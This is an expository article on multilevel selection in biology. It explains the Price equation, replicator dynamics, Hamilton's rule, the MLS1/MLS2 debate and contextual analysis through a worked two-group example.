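# The Price equation and replicator dynamics with two levels of selection

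## Cooperation in groups and the two levels at which it is selected

Multilevel selection is natural selection that operates at more than one level of organisation, most often on individuals inside groups and on the groups themselves. It matters most for cooperation, because the two levels tend to favour opposite behaviours. An individual that spends effort helping its neighbours usually leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that does not, but a group full of such individuals usually grows faster than a group without them. Whether cooperation spreads depends on the sizes of these two effects. Biologists measure them separately using an algebraic identity that George Price published in the early 1970s, regressions of fitness on individual and group traits, or differential equations that track the make-up of many groups at once. These methods can give different answers for the same population.

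### Fitness and altruism

Fitness (w) is the number of offspring an individual leaves, or its rate of reproduction in continuous-time models. A cooperator gives up c of its own fitness to produce a benefit b for others. A defector gives up nothing and produces no benefit, but may still receive one. Altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises that of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* stresses that this definition does not depend on intention. A vervet monkey's alarm call counts as altruistic because it warns the others and draws the predator's attention to the caller. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case, since they have no offspring and spend their lives helping the queen reproduce.

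Sometimes part of the benefit returns to the actor, as when a cooperator both adds to a common pool and draws from it. The gross cost is what the cooperator puts in, and the net cost is the gross cost minus the part of the benefit that returns to it. The behaviour is altruistic only if the net cost is positive.

### Games and payoffs

Evolutionary game theory provides the mathematics for analysing cooperation. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts how the theory caught on among biologists after 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price, who also devised the Price equation, proposed treating an individual's fitness as its payoff in a game. The players don't need to reason, because types with higher payoffs leave more offspring of their own type.

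The simplest game of cooperation is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b greater than c. Two cooperators get b − c each, and two defectors get 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −c and the defector gets b. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) gives an example in numbers of offspring, with a baseline of 3, a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1. Two altruists then leave 6 offspring each, and two non-altruists leave 3 each. In a mixed pair, the altruist leaves 2 and the non-altruist leaves 7.

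Any symmetric game between two individuals with two strategies is defined by four payoffs, usually written R (reward), S (sucker's payoff), T (temptation) and P (punishment).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a cooperator | R | S |
| Payoff to a defector | T | P |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defection then gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. In the donation game, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator that switches to defection gains exactly c, whoever its partner is. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the gain depends on the partner. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism (T = 20, R = 11, P = 5, S = 0), the switch gains 9 against an altruist and 5 against a selfish partner.

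Swapping the last two payoffs, so that T > R > S > P, gives the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals contest a resource. Doves share it with each other and retreat from hawks, while hawks fight. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and an injury costs 6. Two doves get 2 each, a dove facing a hawk gets 0 and leaves the hawk with 4, and two hawks average −1 each, because each wins half the time and is injured the other half. The best reply to a hawk is therefore to play dove. Doves are cooperators only in a loose sense, since they do not pay a fixed cost to provide a benefit. A third ranking, R > T > P > S, defines the Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice.

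Suppose everyone in a group plays everyone else, and let x be the share of cooperators. In a large group, a cooperator's average payoff is π_C(x) = Rx + S(1 − x), and a defector's is π_D(x) = Tx + P(1 − x). The group's average payoff is G(x) = xπ_C(x) + (1 − x)π_D(x). In the donation game this is (b − c)x, so every additional cooperator makes the group better off. In some other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the group does best with some defectors in it. Cooney (2019), in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*, shows that this happens when T + S exceeds 2R, because a mixed pair then earns more in total than a pair of cooperators.

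### Why cooperation disappears in a single group

A group is well mixed when each member is equally likely to interact with every other. To see what selection does in a large group of this kind, suppose that cooperators multiply at the rate π_C and defectors at the rate π_D. The share of cooperators then changes in proportion to the gap between their payoff and the group's average, so dx/dt = x(π_C − G). Substituting the formula for G turns this into

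dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C(x) − π_D(x)).

This is the replicator equation for one population and two strategies, which Cooney credits to Taylor and Jonker. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when the group contains only one type, because selection then has no variation to act on and the equation leaves out mutation. Otherwise, the sign of the change depends only on which type earns more. The equation need not describe births and deaths. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* that models of social learning also lead to it.

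In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so defectors earn more than cooperators at every mixture, and x falls until no cooperators remain. In the donation game, cooperators and defectors both receive bx on average, so b cancels and dx/dt = −cx(1 − x). Increasing b therefore doesn't slow the decline. With c = 0.2, a group that starts with 80% cooperators has 1% after about 30 units of time, and its average payoff falls in the same proportion.

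Cooperators are at a slightly greater disadvantage in small groups. A cooperator cannot donate to itself, so in a group of N it has one fewer cooperating partner than a defector does, and its payoff is lower by c + b/(N − 1) instead of c. This gap still does not depend on the number of cooperators, as *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) also notes for the donation game.

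In the Hawk-Dove game, doves do better than hawks when rare and worse when common, so the group settles at the share of doves where the payoffs are equal, (S − P)/(S − P + T − R). With the numbers above, that share is one third. In the Stag Hunt, the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the hard case because selection among individuals in a well-mixed group always removes cooperation completely.

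Cooperators can avoid being outcompeted if they meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance. Biologists call this tendency assortment. *Biological Altruism* gives an example in which the selfish type has the higher fitness at every frequency when partners pair at random, but altruists who met only other altruists would have a payoff of 11, compared with 5 for selfish pairs. A population that lives in groups of differing composition has some assortment automatically, because cooperators in a mostly cooperative group have mostly cooperative neighbours.

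### Variance, covariance and slope

The methods for separating the two levels use variance, which measures how much individuals differ in a trait. It is the average squared distance of individuals from the mean. If the trait is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, the variance is x(1 − x), the same factor that appears in the replicator equation. It is largest when half the population cooperates.

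Covariance measures whether two quantities vary together. To find the covariance between a trait and fitness, we multiply each individual's deviation from the average trait by its deviation from average fitness, then average the products over the population. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

Dividing the covariance by the variance of the trait gives a regression slope, the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. It is the average difference in fitness associated with a one-unit increase in the trait. If the trait is 1 for cooperators and 0 for defectors, the slope is the average fitness of cooperators minus the average fitness of defectors. The slope does not establish that the trait causes this difference, which matters when the population is divided into groups.

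### Two groups of a hundred

Take two groups of 100 individuals, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Each individual's fitness is

w = 1 + (its group's share of cooperators) − 0.2 if it cooperates,

and offspring are of the same type as their parent. Each cooperator adds 0.01 to the fitness of everybody in its group, itself included. Its gross cost is therefore 0.2 and its net cost 0.19, while the other 99 members gain 0.99 between them. This is altruism by the definition above. One generation of reproduction gives these counts:

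| | 80% group | 20% group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators among parents | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 on average |
| Fitness of a defector | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 on average |
| Cooperators among offspring | 128 of 164 | 20 of 116 | 148 of 280 |
| Change in cooperators' share | 80% to 78.0% | 20% to 17.2% | 50% to 52.9% |

Cooperators become less common within each group but more common in the population as a whole. The slope of fitness on cooperation is −0.2 within each of the two groups but +0.16 across all 200 individuals, because four fifths of the cooperators live in the group whose members average 1.64 offspring, while four fifths of the defectors live in the group whose members average 1.16. Most of the theory uses this average as the group's fitness. The Price equation splits the overall rise in cooperation into a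 positive part from the difference between groups and a negative part from selection within them.

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses when one divides the population into parts. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Simpson, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) traces the phenomenon to Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903. A reversal can occur only if the trait is more common in some parts than in others. If both groups had started with 50 cooperators, each would have produced 65 cooperators among 140 offspring, and the share of cooperators would have dropped to 46.4% in each group and in the whole population.

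The same entry uses the paradox to show that a group with more altruists can be fitter, even though altruists are by definition less fit than their selfish neighbours, and the table gives an example. Biologists have also applied the pattern to microbes. In the model of *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats*, a strain declines in every local population but increases once the populations are pooled, provided that its initial share covaries strongly enough with how large each population grows.

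The gain need not last. If the two groups stay separate and the same fitness rule applies in every generation, the cooperators' overall share rises to about 60% in the fifth generation, then declines, and is below half by the eleventh. The more cooperative group grows to make up nearly the whole population, while defectors keep spreading inside it. A lasting increase requires a process that keeps recreating differences between groups.

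How to interpret such a reversal is also in dispute. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson presented their model of altruism as a case of Simpson's paradox and as selection acting on groups. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, rejects both descriptions and interprets the model without a force of group selection or a value for group fitness. The two groups above clearly show Simpson's paradox, since the slopes reverse. Whether they also show group selection is harder to settle. The counts follow from the fitness of individuals alone, so they are not enough to establish whether selection among groups is a cause in its own right or a convenient way of adding up what happens to individuals.

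### How the question arose

Darwin suggested in 1871 that tribes whose members sacrificed themselves for the common good would defeat other tribes. By the middle of the twentieth century, explanations of this kind, often implicit, were pervasive in the study of animal behaviour and ecology, according to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the idea explicit in 1962, proposing that selection among groups had led animals to limit their own breeding and so keep the population's density in check. In a 1963 article quoted in *Holistic Darwinism*, he credited social life with a "capacity to override the advantage of individual members". John Maynard Smith's *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964) examined how far this was likely to be true, using a model of mice living in haystacks, and George C. Williams followed with a book-length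 critique in 1966. Both men concluded that group selection was a weak force. A free-rider in a group of altruists collects the benefits without the costs and outbreeds the rest, which Richard Dawkins later called "subversion from within". Individuals also reproduce much faster than groups do, so free-riders would usually take over before the group's advantage had much effect.

Most biologists accepted this, and Asher (2025), in *Ronald Fisher and group selection*, describes group selection as unpopular for much of the late twentieth century. Biologists also had an alternative explanation, because W. D. Hamilton had shown in 1964 that selection can favour altruism towards relatives when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost (rb > c), now known as Hamilton's rule. Group selection returned in the 1970s with mathematical models in which selection within groups undermines cooperation, but cooperation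 can still spread if groups periodically dissolve and form again. Hamilton himself used Price's equation in 1975 to show that selection among groups and selection among relatives could be two descriptions of the same change. Kramer and Meunier find that the debate is now about whether the two descriptions really are equivalent, and whether selection among groups can produce adaptations that belong to the group, rather than about whether group selection occurs. Most biologists accept the equivalence, usually on the basis of Price's equation, but the number who disagree has grown.

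## The Price equation: splitting change into between-group and within-group parts

George Price quit an engineering job at IBM at 44 and moved to London in 1967 to work on evolutionary genetics. He wanted to check Hamilton's results on altruism. Lehtonen's *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* explains that he found them grim because they seemed to leave so little room for altruism beyond nepotism. Price confirmed the main results by a different route and found that the same mathematics describes altruism, spite and every other trait under selection. His *Selection and Covariance* (1970) presented the genetic case as a first application of a general treatment of selection. Robertson and Li had each published a similar covariance formula a few years earlier, but Frank's *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (1995) credits Price alone with the full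 equation, which is exact under all conditions. Price extended it to groups in 1972.

### From the definition of an average

Let q_i be parent i's share of the parental population, which is 1/200 for each individual in the two groups of a hundred. If z_i is the parent's trait, the average trait is z̄ = Σq_i z_i. The one unusual step in the derivation is that Price kept the parents' labels for the next generation, counting each offspring under its parent's index whatever its own trait. He let q_i′ be the share of all offspring that come from parent i, and z_i′ the average trait of those offspring, so the new average is Σq_i′z_i′.

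A parent with fitness w_i, in a population whose mean fitness is w̄, contributes a share q_i′ = q_i w_i/w̄ of the next generation. Writing z_i′ as z_i + Δz_i, the change in the average trait is

Δz̄ = Σq_i(w_i/w̄)(z_i + Δz_i) − Σq_i z_i.

Multiplying by w̄ and collecting the terms in z_i gives

w̄Δz̄ = Σq_i(w_i − w̄)z_i + Σq_i w_i Δz_i.

The deviations w_i − w̄ average zero, so we can subtract the constant z̄ from every z_i in the sum that contains them without changing its value. That sum is then the average product of two deviations, which is the covariance of fitness and trait. The other sum is the average of wΔz. With E for "average", the result is the Price equation:

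w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Cov(w, z) is the change due to selection, meaning that some parents leave more offspring than others. E(wΔz) is the change in transmission, which is nonzero when offspring differ on average from their parents. It gives more weight to parents with more offspring. The derivation does not depend on genes, payoffs or why fitness varies, so the equation holds for any population whose members can be traced to ancestors, though whether an identity of this kind explains anything is disputed.

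In the two-group example, offspring are the same type as their parents, so E(wΔz) is zero. The slope of fitness on cooperation across all 200 individuals is 0.16 and the variance is 0.25, which makes the covariance 0.04. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.4 gives 0.0286, the observed rise from 50% to 52.9%. This calculation gives the correct answer but doesn't take into account which group each individual belongs to.

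### Groups as the units

Price brought them back by letting the index stand for groups. Write Z for a group's average trait, here its share of cooperators, and W for the average fitness of its members. The derivation goes through exactly as before and gives w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ), with both terms now running over groups:

| | 80% group | 20% group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group fitness W | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
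| Deviation of W from the mean | +0.24 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Deviation of Z from the mean | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Product of the deviations | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Change in Z over the generation | −0.0195 | −0.0276 | |
| Change in Z times W | −0.032 | −0.032 | −0.032 |

The between-group part is +0.072 and the within-group part is −0.032. They add up to 0.040, and dividing this sum by 1.4 again gives the observed rise.

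At this level, what happens inside a group looks like imperfect inheritance. A group with 80% cooperators leaves a set of offspring with 78%, much as a tall parent might have slightly shorter children. But the cause of the change is selection, and we can show this by applying the Price equation again to the members of a single group k:

W_kΔZ_k = Cov_k(w, z) + E_k(wΔz).

With faithful inheritance, E_k(wΔz) is zero. In both groups the slope of fitness on cooperation is −0.2 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the covariance is −0.032, the figure in the table. Substituting this into the equation for groups gives the two-level form:

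w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov_k(w, z)].

Cov(W, Z) is between-group selection and E[Cov_k(w, z)] is within-group selection.

One can repeat the split at lower levels as long as something changes in transmission. An individual is a collection of genes, and some genes copy themselves faster than others. Frank's *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* gives the example of a yeast whose shortened mitochondrial genomes replicate faster than full ones and can spread inside cells even though they lower the yeast's fitness. The article also points out that timescale matters: if members of a group go through many rounds of reproduction for each round of competition between groups, the change within groups accumulates and can outweigh selection between them.

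Lehtonen derives the two-level form by starting with individuals rather than groups. Each individual's fitness w is its group's average W plus its deviation from that average, w = W + (w − W). Substituting this into Cov(w, z) gives Cov(W, z) + Cov(w − W, z), with both covariances taken over all individuals. In the example, cooperators live in groups with an average fitness of 1.544 and defectors in groups with an average of 1.256. The difference, 0.288, is the slope of W on z. Multiplying it by the variance of z, 0.25, gives 0.072, the same between-group part as before. Price assumed that nobody migrates between groups, but Lehtonen's derivation doesn't require this.

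### Strength of selection times variance

A covariance is a slope multiplied by a variance, so each part of the split is a product of two quantities that biologists can consider separately. Price called them selection intensity and variance:

w̄Δz̄ = β_between × Var(Z) + β_within × E[Var_k(z)].

β_between is the slope of group fitness on the group's average trait. β_within is the slope of individual fitness on individual trait inside groups. If that slope differs among groups, β_within is its average, with more weight on the more variable groups. In the example, the between-group part is 0.8 × 0.09 and the within-group part is −0.2 × 0.16. The variances, 0.09 and 0.16, add up to 0.25, the variance in the whole population. The measure of assortment F is the share of this variance that lies between groups, which is 0.09/0.25, or 36%.

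In this example, selection between groups is four times as intense as selection within them, but it would have almost no effect if the groups were nearly alike. Suppose instead that many groups of 100 form at random from a large population that is half cooperators. Only about 1% of the variance is then between groups. The between-group part falls to 0.002 and the within-group part grows to almost −0.05, so cooperation declines rapidly even though the costs and benefits are unchanged. Price remarked that the controversy over group selection had centered on the size of this variance between groups. Migration also reduces it, and for many species migration is the main reason to doubt that selection between groups can be strong enough to matter.

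### The link to the replicator equation

So far, change has come in whole generations. Over a short interval Δt, an individual that reproduces at the rate r has fitness w = 1 + rΔt. Mean fitness approaches 1 as the interval shrinks, and Cov(w, z) is Cov(r, z) multiplied by Δt. Dividing the equation by Δt then gives its continuous-time form, which *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) also obtains as the limit of the discrete one:

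dz̄/dt = Cov(r, z) + E(dz/dt).

Apply this to a single well-mixed group of cooperators (z = 1) and defectors (z = 0) whose offspring always copy their parent's strategy. The average trait is the share of cooperators x, and E(dz/dt) is zero. If reproduction rates equal payoffs, the covariance is the variance x(1 − x) times the slope π_C − π_D, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C(x) − π_D(x)).

This is the replicator equation. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) makes the same connection for discrete steps, where the corresponding equation divides the payoff advantage by the average payoff. In *The Price Equation Program*, Frank (2018) calls the case with traits of 0 and 1 the replicator problem.

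For a population of many groups, the continuous-time form gives the rate of change in the overall share of cooperators as Cov(G, x) + E[x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)], where G is a group's average payoff. The second term, the within-group part, is the average of the individual groups' replicator equations. In the donation game it is −c times the average of x(1 − x). Unlike the Price equation, which takes each individual's fitness as given, the replicator equation includes a rule for the payoffs at every value of x, so one can run it forward from a starting point.

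### Hamilton's rule from the split

Suppose that each cooperator produces a total benefit b, which its whole group shares equally, at a gross cost c. Fitness is then w = 1 + bZ − cz. Averaging over the members of a group gives W = 1 + (b − c)Z, so the slope between groups is b − c. Inside a group everyone receives the same bZ, and the slope is −c. If V is the variance in the whole population, FV of it lies between groups and (1 − F)V within them. The two-level form becomes

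w̄Δz̄ = V[(b − c)F − c(1 − F)].

Cooperation therefore spreads when (b − c)F is greater than c(1 − F). Adding cF to both sides reduces this to

bF > c.

In a large group, the part of the benefit that returns to the cooperator is negligible, so its net cost is effectively c. In the example, b is 1, c is 0.2 and F is 0.36. The between-group side of the inequality is 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288, and the within-group side is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128. The difference of 0.16, multiplied by the variance of 0.25, gives the same 0.04 as before. With these values of b and c, the overall share of cooperators rises only if F exceeds 0.2. If the groups had started with 70 and 30 cooperators instead of 80 and 20, F would have been 0.16, and the share would have fallen from 50% to 49.3%.

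Hamilton came to regard Price's method as cleaner than his own and used it to derive the rule again in 1970. Lehtonen repeats a story that Hamilton pressed *Nature* to publish Price's paper by telling the journal it could have his own only if it did. In 1975, Hamilton applied the two-level form to groups in *Innate Social Aptitudes of Man*. Khan goes through the argument in an article of the same title.

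Hamilton started with a model of J. B. S. Haldane's in which organisms scatter at maturity and form new groups of n at random. An altruist gives up k units of fitness and adds K units in total to the other n − 1 members. The slope of group fitness on the share of altruists is K − k. Inside a group, an altruist does worse than a non-altruist by k + K/(n − 1), because it gets no share of its own gift. Random grouping puts 1/n of the variance between groups and (n − 1)/n within them. Weighting the slopes accordingly, we get

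(K − k)/n − [(n − 1)k + K]/n = −k.

K cancels, and altruism declines at a rate that depends only on its cost, whatever its benefit or the group size. Dividing a population into groups is therefore not enough to stop the decline.

The result changes if altruists end up together more often than they would by chance. Let r be the correlation between the traits of two different members of the same group. The share of variance between groups is then F = [1 + (n − 1)r]/n, and the same weighted sum equals rK − k. Altruism spreads when rK is greater than k, which is Hamilton's rule with r as relatedness.

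In large groups F and r are almost equal, but in small groups they differ because F includes an individual's correlation with itself. Even strangers in pairs have F = 1/2. In a small group, bF > c gives the right answer only if c is the gross cost and b is the total benefit, including the part that returns to the actor. If r replaces F, c must be the net cost and b the benefit to others. Lehtonen gives formulas for converting between these versions when groups are of equal size. In the two groups of a hundred, r is 35/99, the benefit to others is 0.99 and the net cost is 0.19, so rb − c is 0.35 − 0.19 = 0.16, as before. Combining F with the net cost would wrongly predict that altruism can evolve among strangers.

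### What relatedness means here

In the derivation, r is a statistical association between the types of individuals who interact. Common ancestry is its most familiar source, but the algebra does not assume it. *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011) reproduces passages in which Hamilton drew this conclusion himself. He thought altruism needed its beneficiaries to be more likely than average to carry the altruist's genes, and that kinship was just one way to bring this about. Cooperators who recognise and join one another would meet this condition just as well as siblings who stay where they were born. Hamilton therefore considered inclusive fitness, the accounting method behind his rule, more general than either kin selection or group selection.

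The correlation r can also be negative. In his 1995 article, Frank credits Price and Hamilton with seeing that this allows spite, in which an individual harms itself to harm others more. The "benefit" is then also negative, so its product with r is positive. A possible example is the Medea allele in flour beetles. A mother with one copy apparently kills all her offspring that did not inherit it. If other offspring replace the dead ones, the allele is selfish rather than spiteful, but if nothing replaces them, it still gains because copies of the rival allele are removed.

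The split applies to traits other than helping, and *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* uses it to predict sex ratios. Suppose that several mothers lay eggs in the same patch and that their offspring mate there. Let s be the proportion of sons. A patch with fewer sons has more daughters and produces more grandchildren, so selection between patches favours a low s, with a slope of −2. Inside a patch, a mother who makes more sons than her neighbours gets a larger share of the matings, with a slope of (1 − 2s)/s. Selection between patches and selection within them balance when

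2F = (1 − F)(1 − 2s)/s, or s = (1 − F)/2.

When patches do not differ genetically (F = 0), mothers produce equal numbers of sons and daughters. At F = 0.36, they should produce 32% sons. The formula contains the share of genetic variance that lies between patches, which is also the relatedness among neighbours. A biologist can therefore attribute the shortage of sons to either group selection or kin selection without changing the prediction.

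### What the split takes for granted

The split requires each individual to belong to exactly one group. This is impossible in a population spread continuously over a landscape, where everyone has a slightly different set of neighbours. The correlation r between neighbours still exists in such populations, and Hamilton considered the ability to deal with them an advantage of his own approach. The arithmetic also works if the groups are imaginary. Lehtonen points out that sorting an ungrouped population into arbitrary sets can still produce a nonzero between-group part.

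Groups must be weighted by size. The two groups of a hundred leave 164 and 116 offspring, of which 78.0% and 17.2% are cooperators. The unweighted average of these percentages is 47.6%, which would wrongly suggest that cooperation had declined, while the true share of cooperators is 52.9%. The covariance between groups and the average of the covariances within them must also weight groups by size.

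Group fitness has to be the average fitness of the group's members, not their total number of offspring, because a large group of unsuccessful individuals can easily outproduce a small group of successful ones. Gardner, Lehtonen and most of the literature define it this way. Contextual analysis, the rival regression method, has no term for group fitness and divides the same total change differently.

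Leaving out the transmission term amounts to assuming that offspring inherit the trait faithfully. Suppose 1% of the cooperators' offspring turn out to be defectors. Half of the parents are cooperators and they average 1.48 offspring, so the transmission term is −0.01 × 1.48 × 0.5 = −0.0074. The total falls from 0.040 to 0.0326, and cooperators rise to 52.3% instead of 52.9%. At an error rate of about 5.4%, they would not rise at all. For real traits, the usual remedy is to let z stand for the heritable part of the trait, which animal breeders call breeding value.

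The equation normally uses the number of offspring that each individual actually had, so luck can contribute to the covariance. A cooperator that escapes a lightning strike adds to it just as one that escapes a predator does. Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, notes that one can instead use expected fitness and put the effect of chance in a separate term.

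### Counting offspring or counting daughter groups

A group can succeed by producing many individuals or many new groups. In an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha, group A leaves twelve offspring in four groups of three, and group B leaves twelve in three groups of four. A and B are equally fit if we count individuals, but A is fitter if we count daughter groups. Biologists call an analysis that counts individuals multilevel selection 1 (MLS1) and one that counts daughter groups multilevel selection 2 (MLS2). John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler did much to establish this distinction in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, they thought that biologists had argued needlessly because they failed to separate the different goals of their studies.

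The two-level equation above describes MLS1, because a group's fitness in that equation is the average of individual fitnesses. For MLS2, let Y be a group's number of daughter groups divided by the average number. The change in the average group trait is then ΔZ̄ = Cov(Y, Z) + E(YΔZ). Selection within groups needs a separate Price equation with fitness in different units, and the algebra does not connect the two equations.

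Okasha holds that MLS1 and MLS2 are different causal processes, and that the difference is a fact about nature. He uses the distinction to describe how single cells evolved into multicellular organisms, with the green algae related to *Volvox* as the standard example. When cells first form clusters, the MLS1 and MLS2 measures of a cluster's fitness are the same. Later the two measures are only proportional. In the final stage, some cells specialise in reproduction and others in keeping the body alive, and the organism's fitness no longer follows from that of its cells. Okasha describes this last step as a change from MLS1 to MLS2.

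Bourrat argues that there is only one process. A group consists only of its members, so whatever affects its success must happen to them or through them. He takes fitness to mean long-term evolutionary success. A lineage of groups cannot flourish in the long run while its individuals die out, so some function must connect fitness at the two levels, even if nobody knows what it is. Where the two counts disagree, Bourrat attributes the disagreement to measurements that cover different environments or different lengths of time. He writes an individual's true fitness as its measured fitness plus an error and substitutes this into the MLS2 equation. Expanding the result gives the MLS1 equation plus four terms that contain the errors. If there are no errors, the two equations agree, and MLS2 is a coarser description that treats everything inside the groups as change in transmission.

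Bourrat allows exceptions. If one kind of group left two daughter groups while tripling its total membership, and another left three while only doubling its membership, counting groups and counting members would always rank the two kinds in opposite orders. But groups of the second kind would shrink by a third in every generation and soon have fewer than one member each, so the case requires groups of unlimited size whose size doesn't affect their success. Species are a more realistic candidate, because a species with few members might still split often. Even there, Bourrat suspects that small species go extinct more readily, which would bring the two counts back into agreement.

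Bourrat's argument is persuasive for long-term fitness, but it depends heavily on defining fitness that way. Over a single generation, groups A and B differ by one count but not the other, so a biologist with only one generation of data has to choose between the counts. Bourrat recommends choosing on practical grounds. For an animal with billions of cells, counting offspring animals may be the only feasible method, whereas for a loose cluster of algae, counting cells gives more information about what goes on inside.

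### Populations divided by age, sex or caste

Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, also thinks that choosing between individuals and daughter groups is unnecessary, but for a different reason. Gardner measures success by reproductive value, an individual's expected genetic contribution to the distant future, because offspring differ in how much they contribute. For example, a young queen ant may found a colony, while a worker usually leaves no descendants. A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members' reproductive values, so the total must be the same whether we add up the values of daughter individuals or daughter groups.

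This also deals with a source of error that the simple covariance does not reveal. Suppose that 100 animals hold good territories and have three offspring each, and another 100 hold poor ones and have one each. A gene with no effect happens to be present in 60 of the first hundred and 40 of the second. Its carriers leave 220 of the 400 offspring, so it rises from 50% to 55%, and the covariance between the gene and fitness is positive even though natural selection has not acted on the gene. To correct for this, Gardner sorts individuals into classes whose members differ only genetically, calculates the covariance within each class, and adds up the results, weighting each class by its reproductive value. In this example, the covariance is zero in both classes.

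Gardner contrasts such accidents with the way altruism succeeds. Sober and Wilson had compared their model of altruism to a case of Simpson's paradox in which women applying to graduate school at Berkeley were admitted at a lower rate than men overall, but not within individual departments, because women had tended to apply to the departments that rejected most applicants. Gardner considers this a poor analogy, because altruistic groups do well as a result of the altruism in them, whereas no one supposed that the departments had low admission rates because women applied to them. The two groups of a hundred are like the altruistic groups in this respect, since they differ in fitness only because they contain different numbers of cooperators.

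Cancer is another case where reproductive value matters. A tumour's cells normally die with the patient, so they have no reproductive value. Gardner therefore doesn't count their spread as selection in the strict sense, though biologists often describe a tumour as selection among cells working against selection among organisms. He makes an exception for transmissible tumours such as the facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, which he would classify as a parasite.

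Separating the classes complicates group selection because, when Gardner applies the two-level split inside each class, the units that compete are no longer whole groups. Instead, the workers of one colony compete against the workers of other colonies, or the males of one brood against the males of other broods. He finds that the pieces combine again into a single covariance for the whole group under any of three conditions: all members of a group belong to the same class; the classes within a group have the same average genetic value, as in a group of clones; or those classes all do equally well relative to the average for their class.

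Many real groups meet none of these conditions. A parasitoid wasp may lay one male egg and one female egg in a caterpillar, where brother and sister compete for food. The two form a group, and their relatedness gives ample scope for kin selection. Yet each class has only one member per caterpillar, so neither class varies within a group, and groups can be compared only by comparing males with males and females with females. Gardner concludes that the total reproductive success of such a mixed group may be meaningless, and that biologists might do better to measure something else.

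## Contextual analysis: separating individual and group effects by regression

The between-group part of the Price equation is positive whenever groups with more of a trait have higher average fitness. This can happen because the trait helps everyone in the group, or because the group contains many individuals who would do well anywhere. To tell these apart, we need to know whether an individual's fitness depends on its neighbours as well as on itself. Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, proposed measuring this with contextual analysis, a regression technique from the social sciences. A sociologist might use it to find out whether a pupil's exam results depend on the average income of families at the school, with the income of the pupil's own family held fixed. Heisler and Damuth applied it to whether an individual's fitness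 depends on the average trait of its group, with the individual's own trait held fixed.

### Two slopes for each individual

Contextual analysis fits each individual's fitness with a formula that contains both its own trait z and its group's average trait Z:

w = a + β₁z + β₂Z + e.

Here a is a baseline and e is what the formula leaves unexplained. The slope β₁ measures how fitness differs between individuals with different traits in similar groups, and β₂, the group effect, measures how it differs between individuals with the same trait in different groups.

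We can calculate both slopes by hand for the two groups of a hundred. A cooperator has a fitness of 1.6 in the 80% group and 1.0 in the 20% group. Dividing this difference of 0.6 by the 0.6 difference in Z gives β₂ = 1. Defectors, with fitnesses of 1.8 and 1.2, give the same slope. In either group a cooperator has 0.2 fewer offspring than a defector, so β₁ = −0.2.

To find how much each slope contributes to evolution, we substitute the formula into Cov(w, z). The baseline drops out because it is constant, and the fitting procedure guarantees that e is uncorrelated with z. The covariance of Z with z equals Var(Z), because the traits in each group average to Z. With faithful inheritance, this leaves

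w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Var(Z).

The individual part is −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.050 and the group part is 1 × 0.09 = +0.090. They add up to 0.040, the same total as in the Price split, but there the parts were −0.032 and +0.072.

The reason for the difference appears when we average the formula over the members of a group. The slope of group fitness on Z is then β₁ + β₂, or 0.8 in the example, so we can write the Price split as

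w̄Δz̄ = (β₁ + β₂)Var(Z) + β₁[Var(z) − Var(Z)].

The two methods assign β₁Var(Z), which is −0.018 here, to different levels. A group with more cooperators has more members bearing the cost of cooperation. The Price split counts this extra cost at the group level, whereas contextual analysis counts it at the individual level. This makes contextual analysis closer to Hamilton's rule, because dividing its two parts by the total variance gives bF and −c directly, which are 0.36 and −0.20 in the example.

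The trait Z can be an average, the group's density, or any other property of the group that might affect its members.

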